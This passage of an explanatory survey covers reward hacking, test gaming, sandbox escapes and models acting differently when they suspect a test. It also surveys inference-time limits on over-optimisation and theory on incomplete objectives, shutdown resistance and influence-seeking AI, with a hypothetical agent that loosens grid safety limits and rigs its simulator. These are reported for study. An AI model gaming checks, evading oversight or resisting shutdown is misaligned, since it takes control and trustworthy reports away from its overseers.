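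| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Stronger model | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 67% |
| Stronger model, average of four answers | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 33% |

The stronger model is more incoherent because its systematic errors have shrunk, while its answers vary no more than the weaker model's. High incoherence therefore doesn't mean a model is erratic in absolute terms. Averaging several answers reduces the variance but leaves the bias unchanged.

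Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI risk. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Part of the rise reflects difficulty, since models reason longer on harder questions. But even on the same question, answers with longer-than-median reasoning were much more incoherent than answers with shorter reasoning, with similar accuracy.

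By contrast, deliberately giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a larger budget may help models notice and correct their mistakes. So unusually long reasoning may be a sign that an answer has gone wrong, even if allowing more reasoning helps on average.

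Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence supports this only for tasks like theirs, which had clear correct answers and, in their view, no serious mismatch between the training objective and what people wanted. They warn that where the objective is badly specified, the bias from that mismatch could come to dominate as models improve.

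Selection can also turn incoherent errors into systematic ones. Suppose an agent can't solve a problem and fails in a different way each time, but one failure in 50 happens to pass the tests. If the agent retries until the tests pass, every program it submits will contain an error that those tests miss. Measurements of single attempts therefore understate how consistently a long run can fail.

### Capability and leaving the sandbox

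More capable models don't always game their tasks more. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and held-out tests. Most of the gap came from programs whose parts did not work together, and better programmers make fewer of those mistakes. In ImpossibleBench, stronger models generally cheated more, perhaps because getting around the tests takes some skill, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, found no significant overall trend over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate of reward hacking fell as capability rose, but the more capable models may still reward hack on tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

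Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is a more recent case in which capability rose and one kind of unwanted behaviour became less common. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the model was better at finding security flaws and, in the company's controlled tests, less likely to escape from a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, a previous-generation model, on tasks with checkable results.

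A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic steered an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, away from saying that it suspected a test. In some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

In their own experiments, models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but a model can suspect a test without saying so. To find out whether such suspicion affected the Mythos 5.2 result, Anthropic would have to compare scenarios the model took for tests with scenarios it took for real work.

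## Methods that limit over-optimisation at inference

A fixed cap on the number of candidates is the protection against over-optimisation that needs the least compute. A cap also limits how often best-of-n can return a rare kind of failure, because a failure with probability p in each sample is returned with probability at most np. Choosing the cap is difficult because quality peaks at different numbers of candidates for different prompts.

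The best cap on the number of candidates depends on the prompt. In the earlier example, the proxy overrated one candidate in a thousand by ten points, and average true quality peaked at 2.29 with about 140 candidates. If the base model produces such candidates once in fifty draws on another prompt, quality peaks at only 1.30, with about 15 candidates. Capping both prompts at 15 would lower quality on the first to 1.71, and capping both at 140 would lower quality on the second to 0.83. Finding the right cap for each prompt would require checking many answers to it, and a developer who could do that would have little need for the proxy.

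### Balancing coverage against error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put a limit on how much best-of-n can lose compared with an ideal way of answering the same prompt. The limit depends on the base model's coverage and the reward model's accuracy. They measure coverage by a coefficient C, which is how many times more likely an answer is under the ideal than under the base model, averaged over the ideal's answers. If the base model is correct 5% of the time and the ideal is to give those same correct answers every time, C is 20. They measure accuracy by ε², the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's answers. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors,

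loss ≤ C · log(1/ε) / n + √(n · ε²).

The coverage term falls as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the ideal's. The error term rises because best-of-n can make any answer up to n times as likely. The squared error of the selected answers therefore averages at most nε², and their average error is at most the square root of that. In the ten-point example, ε² is 0.1, so the average error at n = 1,000 is at most 10 points, and the actual figure is 6.3.

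Balancing the two terms gives a best n of roughly (C · log(1/ε) / ε)^(2/3), or about 440 when C is 20 and ε is 0.01. A developer rarely knows C or ε for a single prompt, so the formula is more useful for explaining why a best n exists than for finding it.

Even at the best n, the guarantee for best-of-n improves slowly as the reward model gets more accurate. Reducing the reward model's error ε tenfold cuts the possible loss by a factor of about 4.6, while the loss of the best possible selection rule, about √(Cε²), falls tenfold. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n performs this much worse. When answers are simply right or wrong, though, a well-chosen n comes close to the best possible result.

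### Inference-Time Pessimism

In best-of-n, the same number controls how widely the program searches and how hard it selects. Huang and colleagues propose a method called *Inference-Time Pessimism*, in which n controls only the search and a second parameter, β, controls the strength of selection. It works as follows:

1. Draw n candidates from the base model and score them with the reward model.
2. Give each candidate the weight max(0, (score − t)/β), and choose the threshold t so that the weights average 1.
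3. Go through a new batch of candidates, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the weight of a perfect score.
4. Return the first candidate accepted. If the whole batch fails, return one more draw from the base model.

Suppose five scores are representative of the base model's answers. The table shows how often each would be returned.

| Score | Best-of-5 from these candidates | Pessimism, β = 0.1 (t = 0.5) | Pessimism, β = 0.3 (t = 0.2) |
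|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 80% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 20% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, this rule can make an answer at most 11 times as likely as it is under the base model, however large n is. Exponential reweighting with the same β could make one up to 22,000 times as likely. The rule's limit is why the method's guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. Quality can still fall with more candidates, but not below the guaranteed level.

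With the right β, the method's loss is about √(Cε²), which is the best possible. The developer still has to tune β, because the right value depends on C and ε, but drawing too many candidates no longer does damage.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with small open models and four reward models, drawing about 20,000 answers to each question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, relative to a single answer, on the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K for the smallest and largest reward models. Best-of-n used 8,192 candidates, and the results for pessimism use the β that worked best.

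| Base model | Best-of-n, 1.4B reward model | Pessimism, 1.4B reward model | Best-of-n, 8B reward model | Pessimism, 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With the small reward model, best-of-8,192 did worse than a single answer for every base model, and pessimism prevented this. With the large reward model, best-of-n did at least as well as pessimism, and clearly better for Mistral. The comparison favours pessimism because the researchers tuned β but not n. They say best-of-n performs about as well when n is well chosen, which they attribute to these tasks having only right and wrong answers. The experiments therefore support the claim that pessimism is safe at large n, but give little reason to expect it to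 outperform best-of-n with the best choice of n.

### Whether the size of an error matters

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) object to how this theory measures success. Most reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, which record the better answer but not how much better it is. Multiplying every score by 100 would greatly increase the squared error without changing which answers best-of-n chooses.

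They instead measure a proxy by its *pairwise error*, the chance that it ranks two of the base model's answers differently from the true objective. They measure a selection rule by its *win rate*, the chance that its answer beats a single answer from the base model, with ties counting half. By these measures, best-of-n with the right n is as good as any selection rule can be, up to a logarithmic factor.

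Too large an n still causes reward hacking. The upper bound on the loss in win rate has one term that shrinks as n grows and coverage improves, and another that grows with n times the pairwise error. This bound is much too loose to set n in practice. For a reward model that misorders 20% of pairs, the growing term passes 1 before n reaches 5, even though a win rate can't fall by more than 1.

Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that doesn't get worse with more candidates. The developer chooses a number M, and the program draws n candidates, keeps the top 1/M by proxy score and returns one of these at random. With M = 100 and 10,000 candidates, it picks at random from the top 100. Drawing more candidates locates the cut-off more precisely without increasing the selection pressure. The developer still has to tune M, and the paper contains no experiments. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n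 to remain the usual choice where this protection isn't needed.

The two papers share an author, Adam Block, and their theorems don't contradict each other. Both find that a large n is dangerous and that tuned best-of-n works well when each answer is simply right or wrong. They differ in whether they count the size of an error or only its effect on the ranking. If a selection rule returns slightly tidier code than the baseline 99 times in 100, and once returns a program that deletes the customer database, its win rate is 99% but its expected reward could be very low.

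Win rate seems a reasonable measure for a chatbot whose answers differ mainly in style and helpfulness, but it is a poor one for the programmer, who needs to measure the damage. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error puts no general limit on the loss in expected reward.

### Quantilizers

Drawing at random from the top fraction of the base model's outputs is an older idea. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 under the name *quantilizer*. If the fraction is q, every output in the top group becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others are never chosen. So for any cost that is never negative,

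expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base model.

Suppose one program in a million from the base model deletes customer records, and each such program costs the company $1 million. The expected cost is then $1 per program. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer can raise this by at most a factor of 1/q, to $100. The bound holds for any proxy, and nobody has to anticipate the harm or specify its cost.

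Best-of-100 has the same limit on rare failures as the quantilizer, but the quantilizer has a higher average score. When scores are normally distributed, the quantilizer's outputs average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100, and no rule with the same limit on every output can average more than the quantilizer.

The quantilizer also works well with the ten-point error. The top 1% of outputs by proxy score includes all the flawed ones, which make up a tenth of that group. Average true quality is therefore about 2.43, higher than best-of-n achieves at any n up to 10,000, and it stays there as the pool grows. But q has to be much larger than the share of flawed outputs. At q = 0.001, nearly all the outputs returned would be flawed, and average quality would be about zero.

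The guarantee depends on the base model being safe. If one in a hundred of its programs is harmful, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might return only harmful programs. The factor of 1/q also compounds, as in stepwise search, so applying q = 0.01 to each of five actions in a row could make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely.

A quantilizer limits rare successes as well as rare failures. Suppose the base model finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts and a proof checker can recognise it. Best-of-100,000 would almost certainly return a valid proof, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would return one only 1% of the time. When the proxy is this reliable, a quantilizer loses most of the benefit of searching.

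### Soft best-of-n

A quantilizer treats every output above its cut-off alike, whereas *soft best-of-n* favours higher scores without always choosing the highest. It draws n candidates and picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is the candidate's proxy score. Setting λ to zero gives a random choice, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. With the five scores in the earlier table and λ = 5, it would choose the top candidate 70% of the time.

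Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, a method for setting λ. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and scores from a more trustworthy source, such as a reward model that needs too much compute for everyday use. The method replaces the proxy scores with ranks so that a single absurdly high score can't dominate. It then looks for the λ at which true quality and proxy rank have zero covariance among the selected answers. Selecting slightly harder improves true quality while this covariance is positive and reduces it once the covariance is negative. A similar condition gives the best n for ordinary best-of-n.

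HedgeTune relies on a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too general. In the ten-point example, quality under best-of-n rises, falls and then rises again, and it would do the same if true quality were bounded. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if average quality changes direction at most once as proxy rank increases. Otherwise, a program that looks only for a turning point could return the trough near 2,600 candidates instead of the peak near 140. A developer can avoid this by plotting the whole curve from the calibration data.

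Khalaf and colleagues first tested soft best-of-n on 60,000 answers to one prompt. Their proxy matched the true reward exactly, except among the answers with the highest proxy scores, where true reward fell as the proxy score rose. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, even when this mismatch affected only the top 5% of answers.

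In a more realistic test, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on the preferences of a larger reward model, and reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs. Each of 800 prompts had 12,600 answers. Where best-of-n's performance rose and then fell as n grew, tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak and stayed there. The best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy, when the proxy disagreed with the larger model throughout.

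The same study introduced *Best-of-Poisson*, which runs best-of-n with a random n whose average the developer sets. It has only one parameter to tune, and for evenly distributed scores its result is within 0.007 nats of exponential reweighting. It follows the same rise and fall as best-of-n, so the average n still needs a limit. Tuning any of these methods gives one setting for the whole calibration set, which may be wrong for an individual prompt.

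### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The rules so far limit selection without identifying which high scores may be unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to identify those scores in *From Curiosity to Caution*. A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, so their method, *Caution*, lowers the scores of answers that look unusual.

To measure this, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using ordinary answers from the base model. The network predicts well on familiar kinds of text and badly on unfamiliar ones. Its squared prediction error becomes the penalty:

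adjusted score = proxy score − λ × prediction error.

Best-of-n then uses the adjusted score. Training needs prompts but no human labels, and computing the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the answer.

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B as the base model and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. They trained the prediction network only on answers to GSM8K problems, then tested up to 512 candidates on GSM8K and two harder sets, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (other kinds of reasoning). Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

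| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and also raised the peak, which Inference-Time Pessimism had mostly failed to do. On the harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. This result is better evidence of the reward model's quality than of Caution's, because the reward model's rankings were so unreliable on BigBench-Hard that best-of-512 was almost always wrong.

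Some of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asked the model to give its final answer in a particular format, and Yu and colleagues found that the reward model often gave higher scores to long explanations that did not follow it. In one case, it ranked a wordy, wrong solution first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved that solution down to 996th. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. A filter for the required format would be much simpler, and comparing the penalty with one would show how much the penalty detects beyond formatting.

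Unexpectedly, networks that predicted the reward model's representations more accurately were worse at selecting answers, because they could also predict the representations of unusual answers and so no longer detected them as unusual. Predicting the output of a randomly initialised network, a common technique in reinforcement learning, hardly helped. At n = 512 it reached at most 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 81.0% for Caution in the same experiment.

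Caution can fail in two ways that these tests don't measure well. It doesn't penalise mistakes the base model routinely makes, because they look familiar, and it may heavily penalise a correct solution that is original. Both failures would hurt the programmer if many of her thousand candidates had the same ordinary bug and one used a clever new algorithm.

### Adapting to the distribution of scores

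Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, address the fact that the right strength of selection differs between prompts. Their method looks at the highest proxy scores for each prompt and uses them to choose between soft best-of-n and a more pessimistic rule. A candidate with score r gets the weight

[1 + (α − 1)λr]^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, this becomes exp(λr), the weight used by soft best-of-n. At α = 2 it is 1 + λr, which grows only linearly with r. With the same five scores and λ = 5, the chance of returning the top candidate falls from 70% at α = 1 to 39% at α = 1.5 and 31% at α = 2.

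To set α, the method scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and takes the top K, where K is about √n. For each, it compares the distance to a perfect score with the same distance for the next candidate below the group:

κ = average of log[(1 − r₍K₊₁₎) / (1 − r₍ᵢ₎)],

α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is a constant that the developer chooses. Take κ₀ = 0.1 and 16 candidates, of which the fifth best scores 0.80. If the top four score 0.98, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.90, κ is 1.38 and α is 1.93, so selection is cautious. If they score 0.82, 0.815, 0.81 and 0.805, κ is 0.065 and α is 1.39, so selection is more aggressive.

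Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a "heavy tail", meaning that many answers have proxy scores near the maximum. In the earlier theorems, "heavy-tailed" instead describes the proxy's error, or how far the proxy can be wrong. Hsu and colleagues assume that aggressive selection mostly adds error when many scores are near the maximum, but is needed to find the good answers when few are.

Hsu and colleagues tested three small base models on GSM8K, MATH and college-level mathematics and chemistry questions, with up to 1,024 candidates. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n often improved and then declined as n grew, while the pessimistic rule soon stopped improving. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic rule and avoided the decline. It showed a similar pattern on general instructions, where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement. Their formula for the pessimistic rule leaves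 out the threshold t that Huang and colleagues calculate for each prompt. If the experiments used that formula, they may understate how well the original rule performs.

More fundamentally, proxy scores alone may not show when the proxy is wrong. In tests by Gui, Shao and colleagues, the spread of scores in the upper tail poorly predicted where a limit on n would help. They measured spread differently from Best-of-Tails, so their result doesn't refute it, but it does mean that the link between κ and risk needs testing on each reward model. Hsu and colleagues add that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates and can be misleading when scores form several clusters, as they do with the ten-point error.

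### Reward-model ensembles

Before these methods, researchers had mainly tried to improve the score by combining several reward models in an *ensemble*. The models' scores can be averaged, or the lowest can be used, so that a bad answer has to score well on all of them to be chosen. In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that this reduced over-optimisation. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues showed that ensembles did not eliminate it, as Yu and colleagues recount.

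Like the panels of judges described earlier, ensembles help only if their members make different mistakes. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k models has an error variance of

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k.

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. Reward models trained on the same preferences probably share many errors, such as scoring long answers too highly.

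Ensembles also require a lot of computation. A good reward model can take as much computation to train as a language model, and each member of the ensemble must score every candidate. Yu and colleagues consider this impractical for organisations that train one reward model per domain. Ensembles are still used as components of other methods, and Hsu and colleagues suggest adding one to Best-of-Tails to reduce extreme errors in the scores.

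### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it assumes | Extra cost | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on n | One n suits most prompts | None at inference | Differences between prompts |
| Inference-Time Pessimism | Small squared error on typical answers | A large pool and a choice of β | Can lose gains when the reward model is good |
| Quantilizer | The base model is safe | A large pool and a choice of q | Common failures, and missed rare successes |
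| Soft best-of-n with HedgeTune | The calibration answers resemble later ones | Trusted scores for a sample of answers | Prompts that need a different setting |
| Caution | Overrated answers look unfamiliar | Training a small network and one more score per candidate | Familiar mistakes |
| Best-of-Tails | The top scores reveal the risk | About 50 candidates or more, and several settings | High scores that are wrong in an ordinary-looking way |
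| Ensemble | Reward models make different mistakes | Training and running several models | Shared mistakes |

A quantilizer is the programmer's best choice if she mainly fears a rare disaster and her base model seldom causes one. If her main problem is a reward model that scores strange answers too highly, Caution has the best experimental support, though only from one small base model. With any of these methods, she still needs to check some of the selected answers by a standard other than the proxy, because otherwise she can't set the parameters or tell whether she has set them badly.

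These methods also limit only the optimisation done by the person who uses them. Suppose a company runs its model behind a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and a customer samples the service 1,000 times and keeps the answer that his own scoring model scores highest. The quantilizer can make a failure up to 100 times more likely, and the customer's selection can multiply that by up to 1,000, so a failure that the base model produces once in a million draws could reach him almost one time in ten.

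## Narrow proxies, broad goals and more capable search

Capping the number of candidates or penalising unfamiliar answers limits how strongly a program selects for a high score, whatever the score measures. The damage selection can do also depends on the objective. A reward model that overrates a summary wastes a reader's time. An agent that runs a company for profit could do far more harm, because profit leaves out much of what people care about and many kinds of action can raise it.

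### Three senses of "narrow"

Calling an objective "narrow" or "broad" conflates three properties. *Completeness* is how much the objective measures of what matters. *Reach* is how widespread and long-term the outcomes it scores are. *Latitude* is how many kinds of action can advance the objective.

| Objective | Completeness | Reach | Latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | Low: behaviour on the tested inputs | One program | Small for a model that only writes code |
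| A helpfulness score | Middling: many qualities of an answer, as a rater sees them | One answer or conversation | Small: only the wording, though flattery may work |
| A company's profit | Low: income and costs | A whole company, over years | Very large: better products, lobbying, fraud |
| Human welfare | Full as an idea, partial in any measurable version | Everyone, indefinitely | Very large |

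Profit has low completeness but great reach and latitude, so neither "narrow" nor "broad" fully describes it. Latitude also depends on what the system can do. An agent with access to the test files can pass the tests by editing those files, which a model that only writes programs can't do. An agent that pursued human welfare would need some measure of it, such as reported life satisfaction, which could rise without anyone's life getting better.

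### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an objective with low completeness. The state of the world consists of L attributes, and human utility rises with each of them, but limited resources make it impossible to maximise them all at once. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world until the proxy cannot be increased any further.

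Suppose a software team has ten hours a week to divide between new features (x hours) and security (y hours). The value of its work is log x + log y, but the robot that plans the week maximises only log x.

| Hours on features | Hours on security | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

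The true value rises at first, because the team had been neglecting features. It then falls without limit as security work approaches zero. Between 9 and 9.999 hours of feature work, the proxy rises by only 0.1 while the true value falls by 6.8.

This proxy measures features without error. In the earlier example of the ten-point error, quality fell because selection favoured overrated answers. Here it falls because the robot takes hours away from security to work on features.

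Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could raise the proxy further by lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts, so it would not have settled.

An omitted attribute can reach its minimum without causing a disaster. If a company rule guaranteed an hour a week for security, the value in the example would never fall below its starting level of 2.20. The main theorem therefore needs two conditions. Some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the second condition requires the feasible states with utility of at least u to form a closed and bounded set for every u. Under these conditions, utility eventually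 falls below any given level, whichever incomplete proxy the robot has.

The second condition typically holds when returns diminish or costs rise. If the value of the team's work were x + y, every split of the ten hours would be worth 10 and the proxy would do no harm. Diminishing returns are common, but the theorem also assumes that the robot never stops.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Maximising a proxy that sums any two attributes gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total utility of 14.1, compared with 20 for an even split. If the system starts from a chronological or random ranking with plenty of diversity and well-being, optimising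 any two attributes eventually leaves the designers worse off than at the start. The example contains no data from a real recommender.

One remedy is for the robot to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to do for attributes nobody has listed. Another remedy is for a person to keep changing the proxy. When the team spends one hour on features and nine on security, a little more time on features is worth nine times as much as the same time on security, so the proxy should score features for now. When the split reaches five hours each, the person should stop the robot.

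Updating the proxy in this way works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with changes to its objective. The robot must also be efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one the proxy includes. If the robot might destroy resources for almost no gain, switching it off at once gives the best guarantee.

### Why resources and survival serve most goals

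A more complete objective reduces the harm from omissions, but a broad goal that leaves the system much freedom in how to pursue it raises a separate concern. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their utility functions against change, unless designers counteract these tendencies. A system may protect itself even if its objective doesn't mention survival, because it cannot pursue any goal once it is switched off.

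The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this as the *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that the same intermediate goals help achieve a wide range of final goals. His list of intermediate goals adds better technology and greater intelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) recalls an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine meant only to play the best possible chess turns every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. The goal concerns only chess, but there are a great many ways to pursue it if the machine can do more than choose moves.

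An agent with a long time horizon has much more to gain from preventing its own shutdown than one with a short horizon. Suppose an agent earns one unit of profit in each year it runs, and its owners have a 10% chance of switching it off at the end of each year. Over 20 years it can expect to earn 8.8 units, or 20 if it could prevent the shutdown. At the same rate, the chance of a shutdown during a one-hour task is about 1 in 80,000, so preventing it is worth almost nothing.

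Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call these arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* adopts Dmitri Gallow's distinction between the claim that power would help with most of the relevant goals and the claim that superintelligent agents will therefore seek it. The second claim also requires that the agents reason well about how to reach their goals and act on that reasoning. Which goals training gives a model is a separate, empirical question.

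A competent agent is dangerous when it has great latitude and its objective measures human welfare incompletely. Resources then let it do more of the harm that the objective doesn't count. If the objective captured human welfare completely, it would count the harm done by seizing resources or resisting shutdown, so an agent that maximised it would do those things only where people were better off overall.

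### Christiano on goals that are easy to measure

Profit combines these two problems and is one of the main examples in *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He first observes that trial and error works for goals that people can measure soon afterwards. A campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her is different, because it requires understanding what kind of society would result.

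Machine learning makes it possible to search through far more strategies, which helps most with measurable goals. Profit is at first a fair guide to the value a company gives its customers, but Christiano expects that companies will eventually raise it mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. A police force that tries to reduce complaints and make people feel safer would end up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

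For a time, people notice such problems and improve the proxies. Christiano thinks this work will become too complex for human reasoning, so people will hand it to systems that also pursue something easy to measure. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because many of them really will be getting richer.

In the essay's other scenario, AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training searches over many possible policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence would score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Selection by score can't distinguish it from a policy that pursues the intended goal, just as tests can't distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one that passes them. Influence-seeking systems might behave well until a crisis in which so many automated systems fail together that people cannot recover control.

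Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. One reason to expect it often is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a smaller target. On the other hand, training changes policies gradually, and may produce ones that do roughly the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear doesn't fit a large body of research on agents, meaning people paid to act for someone else, the *principal*. Agents can exploit what the principal can't see, but Hanson expects the resulting losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so principals still gain from more capable agents. He suggests that a twelve-year-old monarch, for example, is not obviously worse off with more capable advisers. Economists have not found smarter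 agents to be more of a problem, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses.

How well a principal does depends largely on whether they can refuse to hire an agent. In the usual principal-agent models, the principal writes the contract and can choose to hire nobody, so a sensible principal does at least as well on average as they would without an agent. Christiano describes people gradually losing that choice. In his account, states that restrict AI fall behind economically and militarily, and AI systems end up opposing large attempts at reform.

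In the usual models, the principal also knows which actions the agent could take, whereas proxies often fail through actions that nobody foresaw. Hanson gives a good reason to doubt that intelligence by itself makes delegation worse, but his argument is much weaker when people can neither foresee what an agent might do nor stop using it.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler argues that strong optimisation can make AI safer if the task is bounded in space, time and scope, and if the objective penalises resource use and effects outside the task. Optimising a car for racing leaves it unable to carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, optimising a translation system for low cost removes abilities that translation doesn't need, including the ability to plan anything else. Acquiring long-run resources doesn't help a system translate one sentence, so stronger optimisation eliminates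 it as waste.

Drexler distinguishes the breadth of a system's knowledge from the breadth of its task. Good translation draws on knowledge of chemistry, sport and history, but the task still ends with the translated text. He proposes to meet very general needs with a large collection of services like translation, including services that develop new services, instead of a single agent with a long-run goal. The collection as a whole would tend to preserve and improve itself, as an economy does, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat this tendency as the will of an agent. He also warns that autonomous corporations could create enormous risks if they used broad understanding to maximise profit without constraint.

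His conditions are hard to meet. To penalise effects outside the task, someone has to know which effects matter, and an incomplete proxy lacks that information. A bounded task limits how far the damage spreads but doesn't prevent it. The robot in the software team handled only one team's weekly schedule, and it still cut security to almost nothing.

The race-car analogy also doesn't match how AI has developed. General-purpose language models translate, write code and draw up plans with the same weights, so optimisation has not removed abilities outside the task. People now have to set the bounds when they use a model, for example by restricting which files it can change and deciding when its run ends. Some users will not want tight bounds. An owner who cares mainly about money has a reason to prefer an agent that looks for any way to earn it.

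### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer who gives an AI a long-run goal has to describe good outcomes well enough that pursuing the description is safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information this takes. A *consequentialist* objective scores outcomes, regardless of the actions that produced them. A *deontological* objective scores the actions directly, as when a model learns to imitate what people do. Scoring only outcomes is attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also places no limit on the methods the AI uses.

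In the model, the designer's true reward for each outcome lies between −1 and 1. The designer writes a proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns how the world works and chooses the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two benchmarks. The *contemporary value* is the best average result of a policy that reflects no information about the world or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best average result when a fully capable agent maximises an objective that reflects no such information. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network might change the world beyond recognition.

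They assume that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. An average result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two. The threshold can be as high as the contemporary value, so a "catastrophe" in this formal sense may be only slightly worse than a useless AI. How bad it would be in reality depends on the gap between the two values, and they argue for that gap informally.

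One example from Marklund and colleagues is an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This leaves the grid open to a catastrophic blackout. The company could rule out this trick once it knew of it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many tricks to exclude in advance.

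#### The toy case

Their simplest case shows why the amount of information can be large. Each outcome is safe with probability p_safe and attainable with probability p_att, independently of all the others. The agent knows which outcomes are attainable and brings about the one with the highest proxy reward. The designer has to write the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be attainable.

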